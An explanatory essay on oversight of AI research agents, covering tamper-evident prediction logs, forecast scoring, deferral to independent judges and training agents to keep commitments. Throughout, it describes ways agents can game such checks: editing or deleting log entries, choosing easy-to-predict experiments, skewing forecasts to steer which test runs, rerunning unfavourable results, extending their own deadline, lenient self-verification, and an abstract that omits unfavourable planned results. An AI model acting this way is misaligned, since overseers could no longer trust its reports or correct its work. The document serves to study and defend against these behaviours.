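The harness can count how many variants an agent has dropped, but a count doesn't show what the agent expected of each one. If a variant leads by 0.9 points, the agent can easily write afterwards that it had expected this, and an agent in a later session that has only the notes will believe it. An append-only prediction log guards against this because the agent records its forecast before each experiment runs and can't change it afterwards. A preregistered plan does the same for a single analysis, but a log covers every experiment, including exploratory ones, and leaves the agent free to choose the next experiment after seeing the last result.

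### What an entry holds

Each entry needs to predict an event that someone else could check. In *rTaste*, where agents proposed small experiments and then forecast the results, each proposal named one statistic, a relation such as "greater than" and a threshold. An entry could therefore predict that "the average lead over pairs 1 to 10 is greater than 0.5 points", but not just that "the new method works better". The agent then gives a probability and states what it will do after each outcome. If it would do the same thing either way, it probably doesn't need the experiment.

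A full entry for session 1 of the running example could look like this:

| Field | What the log holds |
|---|---|
| Experiment | Pairs 1 to 10, new method against the baseline, whole benchmark, listed seeds |
| Event | The new method's average lead is greater than 0.5 points |
| Probability | 70% |
| Reason | The method gained 0.8 points on a smaller model |
| If the event occurs | Run pairs 11 to 20 with the same settings |
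| If it does not | Test a second variant before running more pairs of this one |
| Written | Day 1, 09:12; no results seen |
| Added day 1, 09:20 | The harness launched pair 1 |
| Added day 2, 17:40 | Average lead of 0.9 points; the event occurred |
| Added day 2, 17:40 | Pair 7 crashed when the disk filled up, and the harness reran it with the same seed |

A reader can use the reason to check the probability. If the true lead is 0.8 points, the average of ten pairs will exceed 0.5 points about 68% of the time. A forecast of 70% therefore makes sense only if the agent is almost certain that the gain carries over to the larger model. If the agent thought there was a 50% chance that the method does nothing, it should have written about 45%.

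Failed and abandoned experiments have to stay in the log, with the reason they ended. Otherwise an agent could make ten forecasts at 70%, give up on the three experiments that were going badly and show a record of seven out of seven.

### Making the log hard to alter

The simplest protection is to keep the log in Git and save it before each launch. Every saved state, or commit, has an identifier that depends on its contents and on the commit before it, so changing an old entry changes all the later identifiers. But whoever controls the repository can rewrite its whole history, and anyone who makes a commit can set its date.

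A hash chain applies the same idea to single entries. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same one. In reproducible-science's *prereg*, a free tool for freezing research plans, the first log entry carries the fingerprint of the plan, and each later entry carries the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries for the running example, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

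| Entry | Text | Fingerprint it carries | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs 1–10: lead above 0.5 points, 70% | 35ab (the plan) | 9f06 |
| 2 | Result: lead of 0.9 points | 9f06 (entry 1) | c8e2 |
| 3 | Pairs 11–20: lead over all 20 pairs above 0.5 points, 85% | c8e2 (entry 2) | 41d7 |

Suppose the agent now changes 70% to 95% in entry 1. That entry's fingerprint becomes b872, but entry 2 still contains 9f06, so a checking program reports a mismatch. The agent can repair this by writing b872 into entry 2. This changes the fingerprint of entry 2, which then no longer matches the c8e2 in entry 3. Once the agent has rewritten entry 3 as well, the chain is consistent again, but its final fingerprint is no longer 41d7.

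A program can rewrite a long chain in well under a second, so the chain is useful only if someone else holds a recent fingerprint. The agent can also delete the last entry without breaking the chain, because no later entry refers to it. *prereg* therefore keeps the number of entries and the last fingerprint in a second file. An agent that edits both files can still pass the basic check, and only the Git history or an outside copy will then show the deletion.

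The tool keeps an outside copy of each frozen plan's fingerprint by sending it to public servers, which usually record it in the Bitcoin blockchain within a few hours. The plan's text stays private. The record proves that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that the agent wrote it before running the experiment. According to the documentation, "a timestamp bounds when something existed, never when work began." The harness has to establish that order. It could block each job until it has copied the entry to a place the agent cannot write to, and store the entry's fingerprint with the job. This would also be fast enough for an agent that starts a new experiment every ten minutes. Even then, an agent that seals its own log may have written false entries in it from the start.

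The agent should also add results as new entries instead of filling in blanks in old ones. In the records behind *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper on a model that writes database queries, one registration had a placeholder for details of the run. Someone later filled it in, and the stored fingerprint no longer matched the text. The change was harmless, but a reader who has only the fingerprints can't tell it from a harmful one.

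### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The entry above scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the agent had changed 70% to 95% undetected, the entry would have scored 0.0025.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If an agent believes that the chance is *q* but reports *p*, it expects a loss of

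*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero when the agent reports what it believes, and the second does not depend on the report. If the agent believes the probability is 60%, a forecast of 60% has an expected loss of 0.24, while a forecast of 90% has an expected loss of 0.33.

A short log is weak evidence about whether an agent is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In 20 independent forecasts at 70%, a perfectly calibrated agent should be right about 14 times, but anything from 10 to 18 would not be surprising. To detect moderate overconfidence, a laboratory would need to pool logs from many projects by the same model.

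*rTaste* has such a pool. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single researcher and once as a team of instances, and registered five experiments each time. They forecast whether each event would occur only after they could no longer change the experiments. A separate agent then ran every experiment, usually on one GPU for at most 45 minutes, and a rerun on a fresh machine determined the outcome. Of the 415 registered experiments, 412 produced a result.

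| Model | Events that occurred | Model's Brier score | Score for always forecasting that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |

The last column is calculated from the second and gives the loss of a forecaster who knew only how often that model's events occur. Five of the six models did better than this. GPT-6 Astra looks almost twice as accurate as Fable 5.1, partly because it registered events that seldom occur, which are easier to forecast. On average, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low, and the other four models gave ones that were too high.

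The agents scored 0.192 overall (lower is better), against 0.240 for a forecaster who used the event rate from the other papers. But designing an experiment gave them no measurable advantage in predicting its result. A fresh instance of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five registrations, did about as well (the difference was 0.006 in the agent's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.021). The average forecast of fresh instances of all six models scored slightly better than the agent's own, at 0.179. The study's design may explain part of this, since a registration complete enough for another agent to carry out contains most of what its author knows. Still, a laboratory can easily get a second opinion on a log entry by asking a fresh instance for its own forecast.

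### Experiments that are easy to predict

The term *q*(1 − *q*) becomes a problem when the agent also chooses what to test. In the running example, suppose the agent could test whether the lead holds on a larger model, which it thinks has a 60% chance, or whether the new method beats a model with no training at all, which it puts at 95%. Information theory measures what an outcome reveals in bits, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. A yes-or-no outcome with probability *q* carries on average

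−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits.

| Chance of the event | Expected Brier loss if honest | Information in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.97 bits |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.29 bits |

The second experiment provides less than a third as much information and has about a fifth of the expected loss. If a laboratory rewards an agent for accurate forecasts, the agent will therefore prefer the second experiment, even if all its forecasts are honest.

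The agent can also keep the same ten-pair experiment but predict an event that is more likely to happen. If the true lead is 0.8 points, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to −0.5 points raises the chance of the event from 68% to 98%.

Thresholds varied a lot in *rTaste*, although the agents weren't rewarded for accuracy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required a bound of the confidence interval to pass the threshold, and their events occurred in 25% of their sound experiments. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 usually required only the estimate itself to pass, and their events occurred in 52%. In one case, four proposals tested the same idea, and AI reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three of the proposals set the threshold at 5 percentage points and met it, while the fourth set it at 8 and missed. So the fact that an event didn't occur is a poor sign that the experiment failed. Half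 of the sound experiments whose event didn't occur still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

The agents also ranked their five experiments by how worthwhile they were. The registered event occurred in 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices, so the agents tended to favour experiments that would come out as registered. This is weak evidence that they preferred safe experiments, because they mostly kept the order in which they had written the proposals, and they wrote the obvious ones first.

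### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far we have assumed that the forecast doesn't affect the result. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) drops this assumption. It calls a forecast a fixed point if the forecaster still believes it after announcing it, and proves that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point.

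For example, suppose the laboratory gives more tuning time to methods the agent is confident about, so that a forecast of *p* makes the chance of success 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance of success is 60%, and its expected loss is 0.24. If the agent instead forecasts 100%, which it knows to be wrong, the chance of success rises to 80% and the expected loss falls to (1 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.20.

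For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that other scoring rules can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided the forecast's influence is limited. No scoring rule can do this in general for three or more outcomes. Even a fixed point can be a bad result, because an agent that runs the experiment has many ways to make its forecast come true. It could tune a new method longer than the baseline after predicting that the method would win, or leave a bug in place after predicting that it would fail.

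Forecasts also affect outcomes when the laboratory uses them to decide what to run. Suppose the agent believes method A has a 60% chance of success and method B has a 5% chance, and the laboratory runs whichever has the higher forecast. If the agent reports both forecasts honestly, the laboratory runs A and the agent's expected loss is 0.24. If it reports 4% for A instead, its expected loss falls to 0.0475, because the laboratory runs B and never tests the false forecast about A. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces this problem to a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that a decision maker cannot rely on such forecasts to pick the best action.

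### Separating the forecaster from the experimenter

The most direct remedy is to have one agent forecast and another run the experiment, as in *rTaste*. The agent that ran an experiment couldn't see the forecast and was instructed not to change the experiment to make the event being forecast occur. The proposing agents also knew that all five experiments would run whatever they forecast, so they couldn't use a forecast to avoid a test. Running everything is practical with 45-minute experiments but not with large training runs. A less demanding option is to choose experiments at random, giving every candidate some chance of running. In 2011, Chen and colleagues showed that this can restore honest forecasts, though the laboratory must sometimes run an experiment it thinks is poor.

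*Joint Scoring Rules* instead proposes that the laboratory ask several forecasters and score each one against the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the laboratory towards a predictable experiment, because its rivals can predict that experiment just as well. The rivals should probably be different models, because in *rTaste* an agent's ranking agreed more closely with rankings by models from the same company than with rankings by other companies' models.

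The laboratory could also reward informative experiments by subtracting *q*(1 − *q*) from the Brier loss, where *q* is an outsider's forecast. If the outsider and the agent agree, the expected loss is zero at both 60% and 95%, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safer test. The value of *q* must not come from the agent's own forecast, because an agent that believed the chance was 95% could then lower its expected loss by reporting 72.5%, making the experiment look more uncertain than it is.

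Bits are also a poor measure of scientific value. The result of a coin toss carries a full bit of information but none about the training method. The entry should therefore state what each outcome would change, and someone other than the agent may need to judge whether that change matters.

If someone other than the forecasters chooses the tests, that person can look for experiments on which the forecasters disagree. Valse and Jannesari (2026) did this in *Inside the Trap*, which studies how servers for AI agents can get stuck in a slow state. AI agents helped build two forecasting models, one of them a simulator. Valse and Jannesari chose one test because the simulator predicted that only the first of three runs would get stuck, while the other model's headline forecast was that all three would. The simulator was right about all three runs.

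### Logs in use

Valse and Jannesari's AI agents pushed their forecasts to GitHub, a site that hosts Git repositories, while the experiments waited or ran on a university cluster. Valse and Jannesari could therefore compare GitHub's record of each push with the cluster's record of when each job started and ended. They call a forecast "blind in time" if it reached GitHub before any result existed, and "blind by access only" if a result existed but, as far as anyone knows, the forecaster had not seen it.

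The second label is much weaker. In one test, three of the six runs ended 0.2 to 1.6 hours before the forecasts arrived. The cluster's storage doesn't record when anyone opens a file, so its records can't confirm that nobody had seen the results. In another case, a registration reached GitHub two minutes after the team submitted its jobs, and two had already started. The paper lists these slips and the failed forecasts. One model gave each of three runs a 100% chance of getting stuck, but only one did. Its average Brier score on them is 0.67, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% each time.

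Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports five runs in which a GPT-6.1 Sol agent chose a question, did the study and wrote a paper without research advice from people. The agent kept append-only records under version control, including plans committed before the experiments, a timeline, and a list of claims with their evidence. Its final papers made 83 claims, 54 of which were labeled exploratory in the records. The plans contained decision rules but not necessarily probabilities, so the runs test the order and completeness of the records more than the agent's calibration.

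A reviewer from another model family, Claude Opus 5.5, reran each study from these records and checked that the plans came before the results. It reproduced the reported numbers every time. It also used the records to compare the papers with the plans. In one run, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions with different results. In another, the agent had tested whether satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. Its planned control tests with scrambled data produced changes as large as the real data did. The agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim in such a case but didn't apply it in the abstract. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established any improvement from the satellite data.

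The append-only logs still contained errors. In three of the five runs, a compaction led the agent to treat a message it had already answered as new, and it extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took all times from the separate records of the agent that managed the runs. He also changed his preregistered plan after seeing three results, to count a pilot run and end the series one run early, and he reports this as a deviation.

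Checking that files were committed in the correct order is also only a partial check. In one run audited in *Into the Unknown*, an agent searched its Git history and confirmed that it had committed its plan three days before the full experiment. It then declared that all integrity checks had passed. The auditors marked this message as lenient self-verification.

Other recent papers differ in who timestamps their registrations. *LuthorSQL* relies on its authors' own commit times, and they committed one registration together with the results. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) also uses only local timestamps. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) has GitHub's push records for seven registrations and lists every registration with its outcome, including missed targets and wrong forecasts. For one study in *Estimating the agent actions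 that no log recorded* (2026), an AI assistant prepared and tagged the registration, and the author read the final text only after the runs.

In an earlier study in that paper, 8 of 12 predictions held in full, but this record is hard to judge without probabilities. An agent that was 67% sure of each prediction would be well calibrated, while one that was 95% sure should have expected 11 or 12 to hold. *Knowing the Store* (2026) marks each prediction as held or failed and lists separately the entries that only fixed a method. Counting those entries as successes would make the log's author look more accurate than it was.

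## Deferring decisions to a later session or another judge

A prediction log shows what an agent expected, but the agent still decides alone what to do about each result. Many of these choices are decisions on momentum, which continue the work under way without anyone reconsidering it. In the running example, launching pairs 21 to 30 after session 2 is just the next command to run. Deferring such a choice to a later session or another judge helps only if whatever misled the first judge doesn't also mislead the second. Psychologists have spent decades trying to find out what misleads people in these decisions.

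### People who judge their own projects

In the classic experiment, from Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), participants played a finance executive who gave research money to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how that division had performed and divided a second sum between both. People were most likely to put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves, a pattern known as escalation of commitment.

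Attempts to repeat this have had mixed success. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 people, who instead invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support from a preregistered replication.

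*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) is the most useful study for designing a deferral rule. Senior managers launched an imaginary product, received bad news about it and decided whether to continue. Between 45% and 100% continued, depending on the condition, whereas all 20 academic experts who saw only the later financial figures chose to stop. The researchers then tested five remedies. Neither better information nor asking managers to write their own stopping rule at launch helped much, and some managers later ignored the rule they had written. Bringing in a new decision-maker worked best, marginally better than giving managers a rule that someone else had set. Neither of these two remedies completely removed the bias toward continuing.

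An agent that writes a stopping rule into its own instructions file is much like the managers who wrote their own rules. The results support having the laboratory set the rule or having a different judge decide when to stop.

*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) recommends a judge with no prior beliefs about the project. The study compared people who had decided to launch a product with people who had only given their opinion of it beforehand and then worked on something else for two years. Selling the equipment was clearly the better choice, yet 68 of 130 participants kept the product. Those who had launched it were more likely to keep it, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for what each person now believed about the product. Early optimism had distorted how people read the bad news, whether or not the launch was their decision. Involvement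 in the launch may still matter, because the launchers' estimated odds of keeping the product remained about twice as high and the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that people who preferred an option but had not chosen it reinvested about as much as people who had chosen it. A new judge can also adopt the previous judge's commitment. In *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009), students who imagined the first decision-maker's thoughts and feelings put more money into that person's failing division than students told to be objective. The three experiments had only 33 to 55 participants each, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to keep the first agent's hopes out of a handoff note.

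Making people justify their decisions is less reliable than bringing in a new judge. *Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) is the best-known study of requiring justification, but a close replication did not reproduce its effects.

### Monitoring committees

Large clinical trials often separate running the trial from judging whether it should continue. An independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the trial, compares the treatment groups' results at planned times. The investigators normally don't see these comparisons. The committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, using stopping boundaries as a guide.

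The independent committee knows the protocol and follows the trial from one meeting to the next, and patients normally continue to enroll while it deliberates. Separating the committee from the investigators also keeps them from learning which group is ahead, since they might then treat or recruit patients differently. Similarly, an agent that knows its new method is slightly behind could tune it harder than the baseline.

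The case for these committees rests mainly on experience and argument. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned committees to some trials and not others, so it is hard to say how many bad decisions the committees prevent.

### Do language models escalate?

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials of Staw's task and variations on it with OpenAI's o4-mini.

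| Situation of the model | Result |
|---|---|
| It chose a division that then did badly | Gave that division $4.65 million of $20 million on average |
| A predecessor chose the failing division | Gave it $5.18 million of $20 million |
| It advises an executive who wants to reinvest in the failing division | Supported the plan in none of 500 trials |
| Two copies discuss the investment; one decides and the other advises | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
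| Two copies discuss it and decide as equals | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
| It plays an executive whose career, savings and reputation depend on the failing division | Gave it 69% of $50 million on average |

When the model decided alone, it showed no escalation, and it gave the failing division slightly less if it had made the first choice itself. Its advice was odd, though, because it also supported only 13% of plans to move money out of a failing division. The last row may only reflect role-play, since the prompt gave the model a character with strong personal reasons to escalate. The result for equals is more worrying for deferral, because the easiest second judge to find is another copy of the same model, and having the two copies discuss the decision may be worse than having either decide alone.

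Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in the open model gpt-oss-120B, whether or not the prompt named the effect. People are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue when they have already invested.

These tests describe the past investment in a short prompt, but a research agent's past work fills its context. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) comes closer to that situation. In this study, agents answered questions about invented facts by searching a small set of documents. Some runs started with ten steps along a dead end already in the agent's history, and others started with a neutral history of the same length. The researchers recorded whether the agent ever switched to the productive line of search. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

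| Model | Fall in switching after a dead end (points) | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 34.0 |

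A neutral history had no effect on switching in any model except Qwen3-Next, so context length was not the problem for the others. Describing the dead-end work as someone else's rather than the agent's own also made no detectable difference, which fits the finding that beliefs matter more than involvement in people. Telling a later session "another agent did this" will therefore probably achieve little if the transcript of the failed work is still in its context.

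Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied persistence with self-chosen goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They had 175 people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly choose one of six potions and try to work out its recipe. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either kept using one recipe they had found or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model varied little. Reusing a recipe that works is not evidence of escalation, which means persisting with a failure. But the results suggest that a second session of the same model, given the same information, will often pursue the same goal as the first.

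### What the new judge should see

A later session has no advantage just because time has passed, because the model is the same and only its context can differ. If the saved notes include "the method is promising but needs more tuning", the later session starts from the conclusion it is supposed to check.

The judge therefore needs the original question, the registered plan and every relevant result, including the failures, without the agent's interpretation. Xiao and Yu's second column shows why that interpretation can do harm, at least when some models are judges. Their results also favor giving the judge all the evidence at once. When agents had to search for documents, the rate of wrong answers rose by 8 to 66 percentage points if the first document supported the wrong answer. When agents received all the evidence at once, the order had no detectable effect for nine of ten models. That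 version of the task was also easier in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A fresh context can help even when the model is the same. In Yang and colleagues' coding experiments, the same model with a fresh context was far more likely than the working agent to submit code that was already correct.

The verdict also has to bind the agent. In the shadow evaluations, the agents could respond to their referee's rejections by adding caveats, and a subagent could lift their exploration gate.

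### LoopTitan

*LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which people and AI agents worked under many such rules. They tested whether language models of a certain type improve when they pass data through the same layers more than once, and found almost no improvement. Over 36 days they recorded 482 runs in 12 studies, including 31 that failed or were killed.

The researchers wrote or approved a specification for each study, which listed the models to compare, the settings to hold fixed, the criteria for an answer and a budget in GPU-hours. The agents wrote code, reviewed changes and ran experiments within that specification. The researchers had authority over four decisions, which they could delegate: approving new work or a change to approved work, merging a change into the shared code, launching runs that would exceed the budget, and concluding a study. When an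 agent reached one of these decisions, it had to stop and refer the question, with evidence, at most three options and a recommendation.

A fresh session reviewed each change to the code against the specification. It received only the change, so the first agent's reasons could not influence its review. However, a reviewer like this can miss a fault outside the change, such as a wrong comparison in the specification.

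Code enforces only part of this arrangement. A guard rejects changes to files outside the task's scope. A program creates a record of each run before the run gets a GPU, and nobody can alter the run's parameters afterwards. A checker then compares what ran with the specification, without relying on the agent's account. The checker only reports differences, so the agent is responsible for stopping a run that breaks the specification and for referring other differences to the researchers. An agent could ignore a warning and carry on, though the public record would probably reveal it.

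Another rule lets the agent repeat a run only after an infrastructure failure, never because the result looks wrong. In the running example, suppose the two methods are equally good, but the agent reruns every pair in which the new method loses and keeps the second result. If the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of 2 points, the agent will report a false average lead of about 0.8 points for the new method.

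Eleven of the 12 studies also registered predictions. In one study, the researchers predicted that scaling down the output of some layers would lower the model's error by more than 2 units (thousandths of a bit per byte of text). The registered test showed a drop of 4.0 units, so the prediction held. With three random seeds per model, the average drop was 1.4 units, which is within the noise. Tian and colleagues report both results, and adding seeds is legitimate because the first result stays in the record.

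The gates may not have slowed the work much. In the same study, the agents had launched and checked all eight runs a little over three hours after the researchers published the specification. The study had no comparison project without gates, so it is unclear how many errors the gates prevented.

### A deferral rule for the running example

The laboratory could set the following rules before session 1. The numbers are only suggestions.

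| Decision | What triggers deferral | Who decides | What they see | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the whole approach after a weak test | The test had less than an 80% chance of detecting the hoped-for lead | A fresh session of another company's model | The hypothesis, the design and all results, without commentary | The approach stays open while the agent works on something else |
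| Changing the main metric | Any change after the harness has released results | A researcher | Both definitions and the reason, but no scores | The old metric stays, and the paper reports the new one as exploratory |
| Extending a run | More pairs than the plan allows | A researcher | The cost and the width of the confidence interval, but not which method leads | The run ends at its planned size |
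| Launching a costly experiment | It would use over 10% of the remaining budget | A researcher | The question, the logged prediction, the cost and a cheaper alternative | The harness does not launch it |
| Declaring the work finished | Over a quarter of the budget remains, or a reviewer's objection is still open | A fresh session of another company's model | The original task, the paper and the full run record | The agent works on the objections until the deadline, then submits with a list of those still open |

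The harness can check most of these triggers itself, which is safer than telling the agent to ask when unsure, because models differ widely in when they ask. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the implicit threshold for passing a decision to a person differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. Stating the costs and allowing extended thinking brought decisions close to the optimum, but only on yes-or-no predictions with known costs.

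Whoever decides on an extension must not see the lead unless the analysis uses stopping boundaries or e-values. Optional stopping raises the false positive rate no matter who does it, so a researcher who sees a lead of 1.8 standard errors and grants ten more pairs causes the same problem as an agent that takes them.

If nobody answers the agent's request, the default is to leave the plan in place or keep an option open. Otherwise an agent could get the change it wants by asking when nobody is available.

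### When deferral costs more than it saves

Let *q* be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the judge corrects and *f* the share of right decisions that the judge overturns. If a wrong decision either way costs *L* and asking costs *D*, deferral is worthwhile when

*L* × [*qc* − (1 − *q*)*f*] > *D*.

Suppose the agent wants to launch an experiment that takes 400 GPU-hours, and such decisions are wrong 30% of the time. A judge who corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and overturns 10% of the right ones saves 400 × (0.18 − 0.07) = 44 GPU-hours on average. Using a fresh session as the judge uses much less compute than that. Waiting twelve hours for a researcher while eight GPUs sit idle wastes 96 GPU-hours, so the agent should have other approved work to do during the wait.

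If the judge corrects only 20% of the wrong decisions, the term in brackets is 0.06 − 0.07, so asking does harm even when it is free. This can happen when the judge shares the agent's errors. Agreement among several sessions offers little protection, because correct and confidently wrong behavior can look equally stable across repeated runs (*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, 2026). A model from another company is probably a better judge. In Xiao and Yu's tests, for example, wrong suggestions misled the GPT models much more than the newer Claude models, while dead ends affected the Claude models slightly more.

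A judge with too little context makes the opposite mistake and overturns good decisions. It may order a repeat of a test that failed two sessions ago. Reading the append-only log reduces this risk, but a long log takes time to read and may bring back the beliefs that the fresh context was meant to exclude.

People may also approve requests by habit, especially if each one arrives with a recommendation, so the rule should send them few questions. LoopTitan's researchers approved specifications for 12 studies rather than each of the 482 runs. A laboratory can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally sending them a request with a deliberate fault, such as a metric change justified only by the result.

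An agent should decide immediately, without deferring, when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, as with a ten-minute test on data it has already used for exploration. It should do the same when a registered rule already determines the decision, such as dropping a variant that shows no lead after its ten pairs. If a run is overwriting data or using the wrong settings, the agent should stop it first and ask afterwards, as LoopTitan's agents had to do with runs that violated a fixed setting.

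## Training agents to keep commitments

Most of the devices covered so far limit what the agent can do without changing the agent itself. Developers can also try to train the agent to make good commitments, keep them, and report honestly when it has broken one. These are separate abilities, and each needs its own training signal. A model may follow every plan it writes even though the plans are bad, or it may break its plans often and admit it every time.

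| Ability | What the developer rewards | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Making a good commitment | Correct conclusions under the plan, minus the cost of the runs | Simulated projects whose true effect the developer knows |
| Keeping it | Agreement between the plan and what the agent did | The harness's record |
| Reporting a breach | An accurate account of every departure, with no deduction for the departure itself | A judge that compares the account with the record |

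For the running example, a developer could simulate thousands of projects in which the new method leads by 0, 0.4 or 0.8 points. The agent would write a stopping rule for each project, and the developer would score the resulting conclusions. Stopping after ten pairs would score badly because it misses most real leads, and stopping after 1,000 would score badly because it requires too many experiments. The developer wouldn't need to run real experiments, because a random number generator can supply the difference for each pair.

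### Stop distillation

The most direct evidence on keeping a rule comes from coding. Yang and colleagues, whose agents kept working after their tests had passed, trained Qwen3.6-27B to apply the "twice passed" rule without help from the harness. They call the method stop distillation.

They first let the agent work on 115 tasks with no stopping rule. In each recorded run they found the point where the rule would have fired, cut the run there and added the command that submits the code. This gave 215 examples of stopping. They also took 896 earlier points from the runs, each followed by what the agent had really done next, as examples of continuing. Fine-tuning then minimised

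loss = −Σ [log P(submit | history up to the cut) + Σ log P(the agent's own next step | history up to an earlier point)],

where the outer sum runs over the recorded runs and the inner one over the earlier points in each run.

Each term is small when the model gives the example a high probability. If the model gives submitting a 6% chance at the cut, that example adds −ln 0.06 ≈ 2.8 to the loss. If training raises the chance to 90%, the example adds only about 0.1. The stop term teaches the agent where to submit, and the continue terms keep the rest of its behaviour roughly as it was. The labels come entirely from test output the agent had already seen.

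On 256 new tasks, the fine-tuned agents cost 30.0% less on average over six training seeds, and the share of faults they fixed fell by 1.2 percentage points. Prompting had saved only 8.4%. With Qwen3.8-27B, the same recipe saved 43.2% with no loss of quality.

The controls show what the agent learned from. They were scored with an earlier method, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the figures above, but the differences are far too large for that to matter.

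| Fine-tuning data | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The agent's own runs, with no stop labels | Cost rose by 9.0% |
| Stop labels at random earlier commands | The agent gave up early and fixed 2.2% of faults |
| Stop labels at the time when the rule fired in a different run, away from a passed test | The share of faults fixed fell by 14.6 points |

Practising on its own work was therefore not enough to make the agent stop sooner. Stop labels placed at a plausible time, but without the tests having passed, taught it to quit too early. The stop has to coincide with evidence that the agent can see. Labels based on the hidden tests also failed, because nothing in the agent's history indicated when its code had become correct. A research agent could likewise learn to stop after 40 pairs, but probably not "when the idea is exhausted", unless the developer can specify what that looks like in the record.

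The trained agent also inherits the faults of the rule it imitates. In the SWE-agent harness, where stopping early does more damage, the agent cut cost by 56.9%, but quality fell by 3.2 points, the same drop as with the rule. Even in the main experiment, the change in quality ranged from −3.1 to +1.2 points between seeds, so it is much more certain that the agent reduces cost than that it can stop early without lowering quality.

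The main limitation for research is that Yang and colleagues chose the rule and used it for every task. Research projects need different rules, and an agent trained to stop after 40 pairs would stop too early on a noisier benchmark. A better experiment would put a different rule in each project's plan (20 pairs, 60 pairs, three failed variants) and place the stop label where that rule fires. The agent could then do well only by consulting the plan. The coding runs were also limited to 250 steps, so they provide little evidence about whether a trained habit lasts through several days and compactions.

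### Learning to choose a test

An agent that keeps to its plan will still mislead its readers if it planned the wrong analysis. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 looked for a link between the number of mutations in tumours and the tumours' purity. It identified a few extreme values but still fitted an ordinary linear regression, and it reported a highly significant link that those values had produced. A rank-based test found no link.

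To train a better analyst, the team had a language model write 8,642 artificial tasks, each with a simulated dataset, a question and a known correct analysis. Some datasets had no real effect, some a borderline one and some a moderate one, and the team added missing or invalid values to make the data more realistic. The team first trained two small open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate 3,851 analyses in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached the right conclusion. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task several times and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that score above the average.

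The score for a valid attempt was

0.9 × exp(−|*z* − *z*\*|) + 0.1 if the conclusion is right,

where *z* is the agent's p-value converted to standard errors and *z*\* is the same for the correct p-value, both capped at 5. Suppose the correct p-value is 0.08. An agent that reports 0.03 is 0.42 standard errors away and wrongly claims significance, so it scores 0.59. One that reports 0.20 is 0.47 away but reaches the right conclusion, and scores 0.66. The reward pays for accuracy in both directions, so the agent gains nothing from pushing a p-value below 0.05.

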